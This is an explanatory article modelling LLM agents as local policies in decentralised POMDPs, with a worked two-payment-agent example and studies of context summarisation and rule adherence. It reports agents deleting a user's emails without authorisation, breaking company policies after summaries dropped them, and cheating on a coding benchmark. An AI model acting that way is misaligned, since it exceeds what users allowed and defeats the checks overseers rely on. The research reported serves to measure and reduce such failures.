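# LLM agents as local policies in multi-agent decision processes, and what prompt-specified rules guarantee

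## What is a multi-agent decision process, and what is a local policy?

A multi-agent decision process is a mathematical model of several decision makers that act on the same environment over a series of steps, each with a limited view of it. The standard model for teams with a common goal is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Researchers have used it to describe robots that clear rubbish from an office, sensor networks that track intruders while saving power, and pairs of network nodes that share one channel. Each agent needs a rule for how to respond to what it sees, which is called its local policy. In many recent systems, a large language model (LLM) serves as the local policy.

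The Dec-POMDP generalises two older single-agent models. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the full state of its environment before each action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it sees only observations that give incomplete information about the state, such as noisy sensor readings. A Dec-POMDP has several agents, and each gets its own observations.

### The components

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines a Dec-POMDP by nine items. Other texts differ mainly in notation.

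- A set of n agents.
- A set S of states. A state s describes everything about the environment that bears on what happens next, and the process starts in a state drawn from a known distribution b₀.
- A set Aᵢ of actions for each agent i. One action from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- A transition function T, which gives the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that joint action a in state s leads to state s′. Nothing earlier than s matters, which is what "Markov" means.
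- A reward function R(s, a), which yields one number for the whole team.
- A set Oᵢ of observations for each agent i.
- An observation function O, which gives the probability Pr(o | a, s′) that the agents receive the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after a has led to s′. Agent i sees only its own part, oᵢ.
- A horizon H, the number of steps before the process ends.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With a finite horizon, γ can simply be 1.

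At each step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, the state changes, each agent receives its observation, and the team earns its reward. The agents do not automatically see that reward. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, explain that seeing the reward could give agents information about the state, so a designer who wants them to see it must include it in their observations. The basic model also has no message channel, but agents can communicate through ordinary actions and observations, for example if one can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark.

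The agents are a team because they share a single reward function. If each agent has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, which in general has no joint policy that is best for every agent.

Oliehoek and Amato illustrate the model with the Dec-Tiger benchmark. Two agents stand before two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other, so there are two states, equally likely at the start. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. When both listen, each has a 15% chance of hearing the tiger on the wrong side. The team loses one point for each agent that listens. It gains 20 points if both agents open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. If one opens a door while the other listens, the team's total is a gain of 9 for the treasure or a loss of 101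 for the tiger. Opening any door resets the game.

### Local histories, policies and return

Since no agent sees the state, the best it can do is remember. The local history of agent i at time t is everything the agent has done and observed so far:

hᵢ(t) = (aᵢ(0), oᵢ(1), aᵢ(1), oᵢ(2), …, aᵢ(t−1), oᵢ(t))

If agents exchange messages, the ones agent i sent appear here among its actions and the ones it received among its observations.

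A local policy πᵢ maps each local history to a probability distribution over actions, where πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses action aᵢ given history hᵢ. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action for each history. Under such a policy, the history only needs to contain observations, because the agent can work out its past actions from them and the policy. An agent that randomises cannot do this, so its history should also include its past actions.

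A joint policy π is the collection of all the local policies. The probability of a joint action, given everyone's histories, is a product:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

In the product form, each factor depends on only one agent's history, so the agents' random choices are independent given their histories. Two agents can therefore coordinate their actions only through something that both histories contain, or because their policies were compatible from the start.

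What the team wants is a high expected return, the average total reward that a joint policy earns:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(s(t), a(t)) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1

The average is over the starting state, the transitions, the observations and any randomness in the agents' choices. A joint policy is optimal if no other has a higher J. Every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so a team can achieve the highest J without randomizing.

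In Dec-Tiger with three steps, Oliehoek and Amato give an optimal joint policy in which both agents use the same local policy. Each agent listens twice. If both sounds came from the same side, it opens the door on the other side; otherwise, it listens again. With the rewards above, the expected return is about 5.2 points.

That policy depends on both sounds. Some designers use simpler policies that react only to the latest observation. Amato notes that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they do well in some easy classes of problem.

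### Why decentralisation is hard

A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, a probability for each possible state, without losing anything. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every step. The update requires the agent to know which action changed the environment. In a team, that is the joint action, and each agent knows only its own part of it. An agent would have to predict the others' actions, which depend on their policies and on histories it cannot see. Oliehoek and Amato report that no known summary of an individual history can replace it in general without some loss of optimality.

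In Dec-Tiger, an agent can know much more about the world than about what its teammate will do. After hearing the tiger on the left twice, an agent can be 97% sure that the tiger is there. But under the policy just described, the chance that its partner also heard "left" twice, and is about to open the same door, is only about 70%.

The number of candidate policies also grows very fast with the number of steps. With two steps, a Dec-Tiger agent picks a first action and then a second action for each of the two sounds it might hear, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic policies per agent and 27 × 27 = 729 pairs. With four steps there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs, and with six about 10⁶⁰.

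Better search algorithms help in practice, but the problem is provably hard in the worst case. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected return in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it could guess the right answer and only had to check it. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. The same question is P-complete for an MDP, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, for which the known exact methods take exponential time. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm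 for the Dec-POMDP can exist. If NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, then the worst case takes more than exponential time. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues take the puzzle of whether a huge grid can be covered with tiles so that all neighbours match, and turn it into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and must name the tile that belongs on it. Neither agent knows the other's square, which may be the same one or an adjacent one. They can be certain of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from a single complete tiling they agreed on beforehand, so finding a perfect joint policy amounts to solving the whole puzzle.

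The result holds even when the agents' combined observations would reveal the state exactly, so hidden information about the world is not the main source of the difficulty. Free, instant and noiseless communication removes that difficulty. If every agent can broadcast each observation as it arrives, all of them can hold the same belief, and the team becomes one POMDP with a single imaginary controller. This POMDP is still hard to solve, but usually easier than the original problem.

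Many Dec-POMDPs are easy despite the worst-case theorem, because they are small or have helpful structure. Settling for a nearly optimal joint policy does not help in general, since finding one within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-complete. Checking a given joint policy is a different task from finding the best one. Once the joint policy is fixed, the system is an ordinary random process, and one can estimate its expected return by running it many times. A decision rule in a prompt is a policy written by hand, and Oliehoek and Amato warn that even when someone can handwrite a workable policy for a single robot, it is extremely hard to predict how several robots will perform together.

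### Terms for language-model agents

An LLM processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is four characters to a token, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this estimate can be off by 20–40% for computer code, structured data or languages other than English. The model produces text one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Before the conversion, the software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens.

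The model's context is the text it receives in one call. It usually includes a system prompt, which *SIA* (2026) defines as fixed text placed before every model call that frames the task. A typical system prompt covers the agent's role, its tools, what it must not do, and the format of its answers. A written decision rule would normally go there.

The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. The company's flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*. But a model may not make full use of a text that fits in the window. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows.

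Many current models generate reasoning text, a series of intermediate steps, before they give a final answer. The answer may be a tool call, which is output in a set format that requests an operation, such as a database lookup or a bank transfer. The model only writes the request. Separate software has to recognise it, carry out the operation and put the result into the context of the next call to the model.

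That software belongs to the scaffold, which some authors call the harness. The scaffold builds the context, runs the tools, passes messages between agents and extracts actions from the model's output. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the layer that mediates between the LLM and its environment. *SIA* includes the system prompt in the scaffold, but separating them is clearer when the question is whether a behaviour depends on the wording of a prompt or on program code.

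### Two agents and one account

Suppose a company runs two payment agents, A and B, which draw on a single account that holds $14,000. Each agent is an LLM with a system prompt and a scaffold, and each has one request to handle, a supplier's invoice for $3,000. Both system prompts contain the same rule: approve a payment only if at least $10,000 would remain in the account afterwards. The example can be written as a Dec-POMDP as follows.

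| Component | In the payment example |
| --- | --- |
| Agents | A and B |
| States | The balance, and the status of each request (pending, paid or declined). At the start the balance is $14,000 and both requests are pending. |
| Actions of each agent | Read the balance with a tool; approve its own request; decline its own request; wait |
| Observations of each agent | Its own invoice at the start; the current balance after a reading; a confirmation after it approves or declines; nothing after it waits |
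| Transitions | An approval moves $3,000 out of the account. A refusal closes the request. Reading and waiting change nothing. |
| Shared reward | 1 point for each invoice paid, and a loss of 100 points if the balance falls below $10,000 |
| Horizon | Four steps, with no discounting |

The bank pays any approved invoice that the balance can cover. It has no $10,000 limit of its own, so the limit appears only in the two prompts and in the reward, which expresses what the company considers a good outcome.

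Under the rule, an agent that has read a balance b and has an invoice for x may approve the payment only if b − x ≥ 10,000. If agent A reads the balance in the first step, its local history then consists of its invoice, the action "read the balance" and the observation "$14,000". The payment would leave $11,000, so the rule allows A to approve it, but a local policy that waited or declined at this history would also comply.

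Agents A and B cannot observe each other's invoices, readings or decisions, and they cannot send each other messages. A message tool would add an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver, with no other changes needed to the table.

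## How do prompts, tool calls and messages form an agent's local history?

An LLM agent's transcript contains the system prompt, incoming requests, reasoning text, tool calls and their results, and any messages the agent sent or received. To treat the agent as a local policy, we have to decide which of these are actions, which are observations and which belong to the policy itself.

### Sorting the transcript

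Whether text counts as an action or an observation depends mostly on its direction. Text that leaves the agent and can affect something outside it is an action, such as a tool call, a message to another agent or a final answer. Text that arrives is an observation, such as a tool's result, an error report, a message or a new request. A received message is an observation even if it is worded as a command.

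*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) formalises LLM teams by treating the text that reaches an agent at each turn as its observation and the whole response it generates, including any communication, as its action. The sender's and the receiver's records of a message can differ, for example if the scaffold cuts a long message before delivery.

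*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) also includes past rewards in the history, which suits a Dec-POMDP only if the agents can observe those rewards.

The system prompt can be treated as the first observation in the agent's history or as a fixed parameter of its policy. In the first case, the policy consists of the model and its scaffold, and a new rule is a new input to the same policy. In the second, the policy is π(a | h; p), where p is the prompt, and a new rule makes a new policy. Both treatments give the same action probabilities within a single run, and both allow two agents to coordinate through an identical prompt.

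Treating the prompt as a fixed parameter makes it easier to compare a rule with the behaviour it produces. But a rule is fixed in practice only if the scaffold supplies it in full at every call, and a scaffold may shorten or delete old text. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) delivered the same company policies through several channels, had the scaffold summarise the conversation, and then requested something that the policy prohibited. Summarising caused no additional violations when the policy was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool's output.

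Private reasoning text is harder to place, because it changes nothing in the environment and no other agent sees it. If the scaffold deletes it after each call, it is only a step in computing the action. The policy then averages over every reasoning text r that the model might have produced:

π(a | h) = Σᵣ Pr(r | h) × Pr(a | h, r)

If the scaffold keeps the agent's reasoning for later calls, later actions can depend on it, so a full description of the policy has to include that reasoning in the history.

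How much this matters varies between models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could reproduce machine-learning papers, using a scaffold that replaced long transcripts with summaries. When they removed the reasoning text before each summary, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop.

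### One payment agent's history

Suppose payment agent A reads the balance at step 0, approves its invoice at step 1 and reads the balance again at step 2. Its transcript might look like this:

| In the transcript | In the formalism |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt with the $10,000 rule | Parameter p, or a first observation |
| Invoice for $3,000 | Observation o(0) |
| Reasoning: check the balance first | Private text |
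| Tool call: read the balance | Action a(0) |
| Tool result: $14,000 | Observation o(1) |
| Reasoning: $11,000 would remain, so the rule allows payment | Private text |
| Tool call: approve the invoice | Action a(1) |
| Tool result: payment confirmed | Observation o(2) |
| Tool call: read the balance | Action a(2) |
| Tool result: $8,000 | Observation o(3) |

With the prompt as a parameter and the reasoning deleted, agent A's local history at step 3 is:

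h(3) = (invoice for $3,000, read, $14,000, approve, confirmed, read, $8,000)

A's local history begins with an observation because the invoice arrives before A acts. The last entry is A's only evidence about agent B. It shows that the balance has fallen by $6,000, and A paid only $3,000, so B must have paid its own invoice.

### Why the history can serve as a state

A state has to contain everything in the past that is relevant to what happens next. An agent's local history can serve as a state if the other agents' policies stay fixed.

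Agent i's next observation depends on the environment's state s, on its own action, and on the other agents' actions. Those actions depend on the other agents' histories, through their policies. Write −i for "all agents except i". Given agent i's history, each combination of s and h₋ᵢ has a definite probability, so the next observation oᵢ′ does too:

Pr(oᵢ′ | hᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ Pr(s, h₋ᵢ | hᵢ) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h₋ᵢ) × Pr(oᵢ′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

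The sum runs over s, h₋ᵢ and a₋ᵢ. The next history is the current one with aᵢ and oᵢ′ added, so it too depends only on the current history and action. The same argument works for the expected reward. Agent i therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are its own histories. But the histories grow with every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state.

In the payment example, suppose B reads the balance at step 0, then at step 1 approves its invoice with probability 0.9 and otherwise declines it. A's second reading in the table will then be $8,000 with probability 0.9 and $11,000 with probability 0.1.

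Suppose someone edits B's prompt so that B holds every payment until step 3. With the same history and the same action, A will now see $11,000 for certain. A's history doesn't record the edit. Changing B's model, temperature or scaffold could have a similar effect. So could a teammate that learns between tasks, because its policy differs from one task to the next.

A modeller can sometimes repair this by including B's current version in the hidden state. For example, if B runs one of two known versions, with known probabilities of switching between them, this makes A's history a valid state again, although A may be less certain about what comes next. The modeller can't do this for an unforeseen edit.

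### When the context is not the whole history

In a short task, the scaffold can append each new item to the context, which then contains the full history. In a longer task, the history can exceed the context window. Developers also shorten contexts that would fit, to limit the accuracy lost with longer text. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported losses of 13.9% to 85%, even when the context contains all the relevant information.

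Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe an agent that acts on a memory m instead of its history. After each step, an update function U computes the new memory from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation:

m(t+1) = U(m(t), a(t), o(t+1))

The agent then chooses its action from π(a | m). In a team, each agent has its own π and U. Wilson (2025) points out in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* that if U only adds the new items to the old memory, the result is the usual policy over full histories. Truncation, summarising and retrieval are other choices of U.

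Truncation keeps the most recent items and deletes older ones. Salle and colleagues tested a milder version that keeps old tool calls but replaces their results with a placeholder, so the agent can still tell what it did but loses part of what it observed.

Summarising, or compaction, usually starts when the context reaches a set length. A model writes a summary, and the scaffold replaces the older text with it. Some scaffolds keep the last few turns word for word, as in *CompactionRL* (2026). In the formal account in *RECAP* (2026), each later summary draws on the previous summary and whatever has happened since. If one summary omits a fact, later ones can recover it only if the agent comes across it again. The model samples the summary, so U is random, and the same history can lead to different memories.

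With retrieval, the full record stays in a file or database, and selected parts return to the context. If the scaffold selects them, the selection is part of U. If the agent searches with a tool, the search is an action and the result is an observation. Keeping the full record does not ensure that the agent uses it well. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. No model did measurably better than with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

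The memory update is part of the local policy, so a new summariser can change an agent's behaviour even if its model and prompt stay the same. Chen showed this with an agent whose decisions were made by GLM-5.1. The agent broke a company policy in 7% of episodes when GLM-5.1 also wrote the summaries, and in 53% when DeepSeek wrote them. Each condition had only 15 episodes, but the gap is large.

### When a summary loses nothing

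A summary can be much shorter than the history and still be just as useful for making decisions. It is then called an information state. Write σ(h) for the summary of history h. It is an information state if three conditions hold:

- For every history and action, the summary gives the same expected reward as the full history: E[R | h, a] = r̂(σ(h), a), for some function r̂.
- It predicts the next observation equally well: Pr(o′ | h, a) = P̂(o′ | σ(h), a), for some function P̂.
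- The new summary follows from the old one, the action and the new observation, without another look at the history.

Sinha and Mahajan explain that an agent with such a summary can do as well as any agent that uses the full history. Their result is for a single agent, but it also applies to one member of a team when the other policies are fixed, because that member then faces a single-agent problem. In that case, r̂ and P̂ depend on the teammates' policies. If those policies are not yet fixed, there is no single prediction for the summary to preserve, so the result does not conflict with Oliehoek and Amato's point that no known summary can replace individual histories in general.

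A plausible summary can fail, as the payment agents show. Suppose A's invoice is still open at step 3 in two different histories. A read a balance of $14,000 at step 0 and then waited twice in the first history, but waited twice and then read $14,000 at step 2 in the second. A summary of either might be "balance $14,000, invoice open", which omits when A read the balance.

B's original policy approves with probability 0.9 at step 1, so in the history with the early reading, there is a 90% chance that B has since taken $3,000. If it has, approving A's invoice would bring the balance down to $8,000, so the expected reward for approving is 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 points. The history with the late reading shows that B declined, so approving earns 1 point for certain. The summary predicts the reward and the next balance less well than the history does. The $10,000 rule is still in the system prompt,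 but the summary omits how old the balance is, which A needs to apply the rule sensibly. Adding the step at which A read the balance to the summary would fix this.

Few practical summaries will meet the conditions exactly. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) relaxes them. The expected reward computed from the summary may be wrong by up to ε, and the predicted distribution over what comes next may differ from the true one by up to δ, on a chosen measure of distance between distributions. The loss in return is then at most an amount that depends on ε and δ and shrinks to zero as they do.

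Chen and colleagues, who train agents with learned belief summaries, use a weaker condition, which requires the summary to predict the return under the team's current policies as well as all the available information does. Such a summary is good enough to evaluate those policies, but may omit information that a better policy would need.

A lossy memory can also make the best policy a random one, whereas an agent with its full history never needs to randomise. Sinha and Mahajan give an example with three hidden states in which the agent observes nothing and remembers nothing. If it must use the same rule at every step, it does best by randomising, taking one of its two actions about 39% of the time. If the rule can vary with the step number, randomising is unnecessary again. They explain that an agent with a lossy memory faces a decentralised control problem even when it is alone, because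 it has different information at different times, much as teammates do.

### What summaries leave out in practice

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent an instruction that a summary could easily lose. The user asked it to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised it, and a scripted message that did not authorise any deletion told the agent to continue. The agent deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction.

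Restating the instruction after the summary reduced the count to 13 rather than zero, possibly because the summary had also changed the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent working from a summary cannot tell a plan the summariser wrote from a fact the environment established. Most of the 29 summarising prompts it surveys instruct the summariser to include decisions and next steps, so such plans are probably common.

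Omitting a rule from a summary can be enough to cause violations. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the company policy, the model violated the policy in 60% of cases. Adding the policy back to the same summary reduced the rate to zero. Across seven models, summarising raised violations from 0% to 30%. For a rule against purchases above $100, the increase was 43 points. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which makes the problem worse. When the limit was raised from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%.

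These losses don't always show up in ordinary benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues found that two models with context windows of about a million tokens scored about the same whether the scaffold summarised early or late. In a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, however, the first summary had lost an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth had lost 1.93, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

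The agent could reread its work after a summary because the work was in files, which the formalism treats as part of the environment. The summary could therefore omit the files' contents with little harm. The rules existed only in the context, so the agent could not recover a rule from the environment if the summary omitted it. However, these losses do not show that forgetting caused the cheating, because cheating in these runs began before the first summary.

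Estimates of how much survives vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summarisers kept only 17% of such instructions on average, but they mostly tested smaller open-weight models with instructions inserted into unrelated conversations. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next summary. Their figure is probably a better guide to deployed coding agents, although the sample is small and an LLM judged what had survived. In those sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

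A simple remedy is to store rules separately and add them back after every summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions in Wang and colleagues' controlled tests. In Chen's tests, a similar method brought violations back to zero using about 47 tokens. The remedy protects the rules, but not facts such as the age of a balance reading.

### DecArena: does more history help?

In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) varied what agents remember in a task they modelled as a Dec-POMDP. Between 10 and 1,000 agents form a network in which each can contact only its neighbours, about six on average. There are 372 software tools, each owned by one agent. One agent receives a text string and instructions to process it with certain named tools, for example by running two tools on it and combining their outputs with a third. No agent has a directory of owners, so the agents must find the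 tools by passing requests along. Each tool's output depends on a secret key, so a model cannot guess the answer.

The simplest design, Reflex, acts only on the current observation. Reflex + History adds a log of the agent's earlier requests, contacts, actions and errors within the task. GraphHarness, which Cheng and colleagues propose, also keeps notes from one task to the next about which neighbours lead to which tools. Agents start these notes during a warm-up, when they exchange information with their neighbours on separate practice tasks. An LLM updates the notes as results come in. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

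| Model | Reflex | Reflex + History | GraphHarness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 12B | 5.0 | 3.7 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 6.4 | 6.2 | 30.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2.5 | 2.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.5 | 2.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 3.3 | 3.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.2 | 5.0 | 53.7 |

Adding the raw history made almost no difference. Three models did slightly better and three slightly worse, probably because the log contains little about where the tools are. The tasks are feasible, since success ranged from 16% to 73% when agents forwarded every request to all their neighbours. This approach required a large number of messages.

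GraphHarness did far better, but part of the gain came from the extra information its agents gather during the warm-up, rather than from the form in which they store it. On the three models for which Cheng and colleagues report both versions, the success rate was between 17.5% and 20.6% with the notes alone, and between 28.1% and 38.9% with the warm-up added. Memory across tasks was also not enough by itself. A design that stored successful past attempts completed less than 2% of tasks on the same models, fewer than Reflex, which has no memory.

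Cheng and colleagues also replaced some teammates with saboteurs that forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour. GraphHarness's success rate fell from 53.7% to 22.5% with one saboteur, 13.5% with two and 3.2% with three. An ordinary change to a teammate's prompt or model would rarely do so much damage, but the result shows how much the value of an agent's policy can depend on policies it cannot observe.

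## How does a written rule become a stochastic policy?

A local policy gives every action a probability at every history. An LLM agent turns a written rule into such a policy in three steps. The scaffold puts the rule and the history into a context, the model samples an output, and a parser in the scaffold extracts an action from that output. The resulting action probabilities at each history are the agent's induced policy.

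### From text to action probabilities

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) writes the three steps as π(s) = O(f(I(s))). The encoder I describes the state s in words, the model f answers, and the parser O turns the answer into an action. The paper fixes the model's random seed so that each state leads to a single action, which lets a program check the policy exhaustively. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses a more general version, in which the agent acts on its history and samples its output.

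Let c be the context that the scaffold builds from the local history h and the prompt p. The model generates an output y = (y₁, …, yₖ) one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the context and on the tokens before it:

Pr(y | c) = Pr(y₁ | c) × Pr(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × Pr(yₖ | c, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The temperature T affects every factor. If z(v) is the model's score for token v, the probability of v is exp(z(v)/T) divided by the sum of exp(z(w)/T) over all tokens w.

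Many outputs express the same action in different words. The probability of an action is therefore a sum over all the outputs that the parser maps to it:

π(a | h; p) = Σ Pr(y | c), over every y with parse(y) = a

Each y includes any reasoning text, so the sum already includes the average over reasoning described earlier. Stephens and Salawu (2025) write this average as an integral in *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies*. If a model summarises the history, the context is also random, and the formula must also average over contexts.

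The sum has too many terms to compute directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of only 20 tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). In practice, one estimates the probabilities by running the agent many times from the same history.

When an output contains no readable action, Gross and colleagues' parser returns a default action or raises an error. If the parser has a default, the probability of that action is the chance that the model outputs it plus the chance that parsing fails.

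### The payment agent, with numbers

Suppose payment agent A waits twice and then reads a balance of $11,000, because agent B has already paid its own invoice. Paying A's invoice would leave $8,000, so the rule forbids it. Suppose also that A reasons correctly 95% of the time and, in the other 5%, compares $10,000 with the current balance instead of the balance after payment. The probabilities in the table are invented.

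| Output | If the reasoning is correct | If it is mistaken | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 0 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Decline | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.895 |
| Wait | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| No readable action | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

The overall probability of approval is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. If the default action is to wait, the probability of waiting rises to 0.060 and approval stays at 0.045. If the default is to approve, perhaps because the company wants to avoid late payments, approval rises to 0.065. A scaffold that repeats the same call until it gets a readable action would divide the other probabilities by 0.98, raising approval to about 0.046.

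The parser can also misread an output. Suppose the unreadable 2% are refusals in prose, such as "I cannot approve this payment". A parser that searches for the word "approve" would count them as approvals, which again gives 0.065.

Differences of this kind can be large. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one model's answers to 1,319 maths problems and scored the same text with three rules for finding the final answer. Accuracy was 90.37% under one rule, 87.87% under another and 54.59% under the loosest, which often picked a number from the middle of the working.

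### Departures from the rule

A written rule divides the actions at a history into those it allows and those it does not. The departure rate at history h is the total probability that the induced policy gives to the second group:

D(h) = Σ π(a | h; p), over every a that the rule does not allow at h

With waiting as the default, agent A's departure rate at the history above is 0.045. At a history where A has just read $14,000, the rate is zero whatever A does, because the rule allows every action there. A low departure rate doesn't show that an agent is useful, since an agent that declined every invoice would never depart from the rule but would earn no points.

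The induced policy gives action probabilities at every history, but the rule may leave the action unspecified or ambiguous at some of them. The payment rule doesn't specify how to choose between waiting and declining. It is also unclear what the rule requires when A read $14,000 at step 0 and has waited since. A may approve if the author meant the balance in the latest reading, but if the author meant the true balance, the answer depends on what B has done, which A has not observed. Someone has to settle the meaning before counting departures from the rule, or the count will partly measure disagreement about what the rule means.

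Some rules state probabilities, and for those the departure rate is too crude. Take a rule that says to approve with probability 0.5 and otherwise wait, and suppose the agent approves with probability 0.70, waits with 0.28 and declines with 0.02. The departure rate is only 0.02, since declining is the one action the rule excludes. The total variation distance captures the rest. Write ρ(a | h) for the probability that the rule states:

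TV(h) = ½ Σ |π(a | h; p) − ρ(a | h)|, over every action a

The total variation distance here is ½ × (0.20 + 0.22 + 0.02) = 0.22. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the rule and the agent assign to any set of actions. It occurs for "wait", which the rule assigns 0.50 and the agent assigns 0.28.

### Same prompt, different policy

The prompt is only one input to the induced policy, so changing another input can change the policy even if the rule's wording stays the same.

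Temperature affects how often an agent chooses each action. Hydari and Iqbal give an invented customer-service agent four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent looks up the order 87% of the time and denies the request 0.1% of the time. At 2.0, it looks up the order 45% of the time and denies the request 8% of the time.

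In a real agent, the temperature acts on every token of the reasoning and the action, so its effect on behavior is less regular. Gurjar and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It picked the best option 10% of the time at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, 13% at 1.0 and 68% at 1.5, but temperatures above 1 also produced more invalid outputs. Much of the extra variety at a high temperature can be superficial. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) mentions phone-control agents that tap different points on the same button. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), raising one model's temperature above zero hardly changed its main tool-use score, from 75.47% to 75.60%, but reduced runs stuck in repetition from 34 to 22 per 1,000.

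The tool list affects the policy because the scaffold writes tool descriptions into the context. A new tool adds an action and may also shift the probabilities of existing actions.

Model changes can be harder to notice. According to *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a provider may serve versions of a model at different levels of numerical precision under the same name. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a lower-precision copy and found similar scores in general knowledge and maths, but the copy solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. That gap could be due to chance, and a second model showed no drop.

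Developers can't always control or even see these settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a developer sets. The client software in *AgentFairBench* (2026) did not expose the temperature or the seed, so the researchers could not tell what sampling settings their agents had used.

### Why temperature zero may not give identical outputs

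At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token at every step instead of drawing one at random (greedy decoding), so the induced policy should be deterministic. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed should make the random draws repeat. According to Hydari and Iqbal, two copies of a model will write the same text if they have the same weights, context, decoding settings and random-number state, and if the same context always produces the same scores. Served models often don't meet the last condition.

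Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software on its graphics processors adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The model's scores for possible next tokens then differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards then follows from a different text.

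Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that identical ordinary calls to a model can give different results because they are processed in different batches, not because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as is often claimed. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control which other requests are in the batch. *DiFR* (2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can also depend on the other requests.

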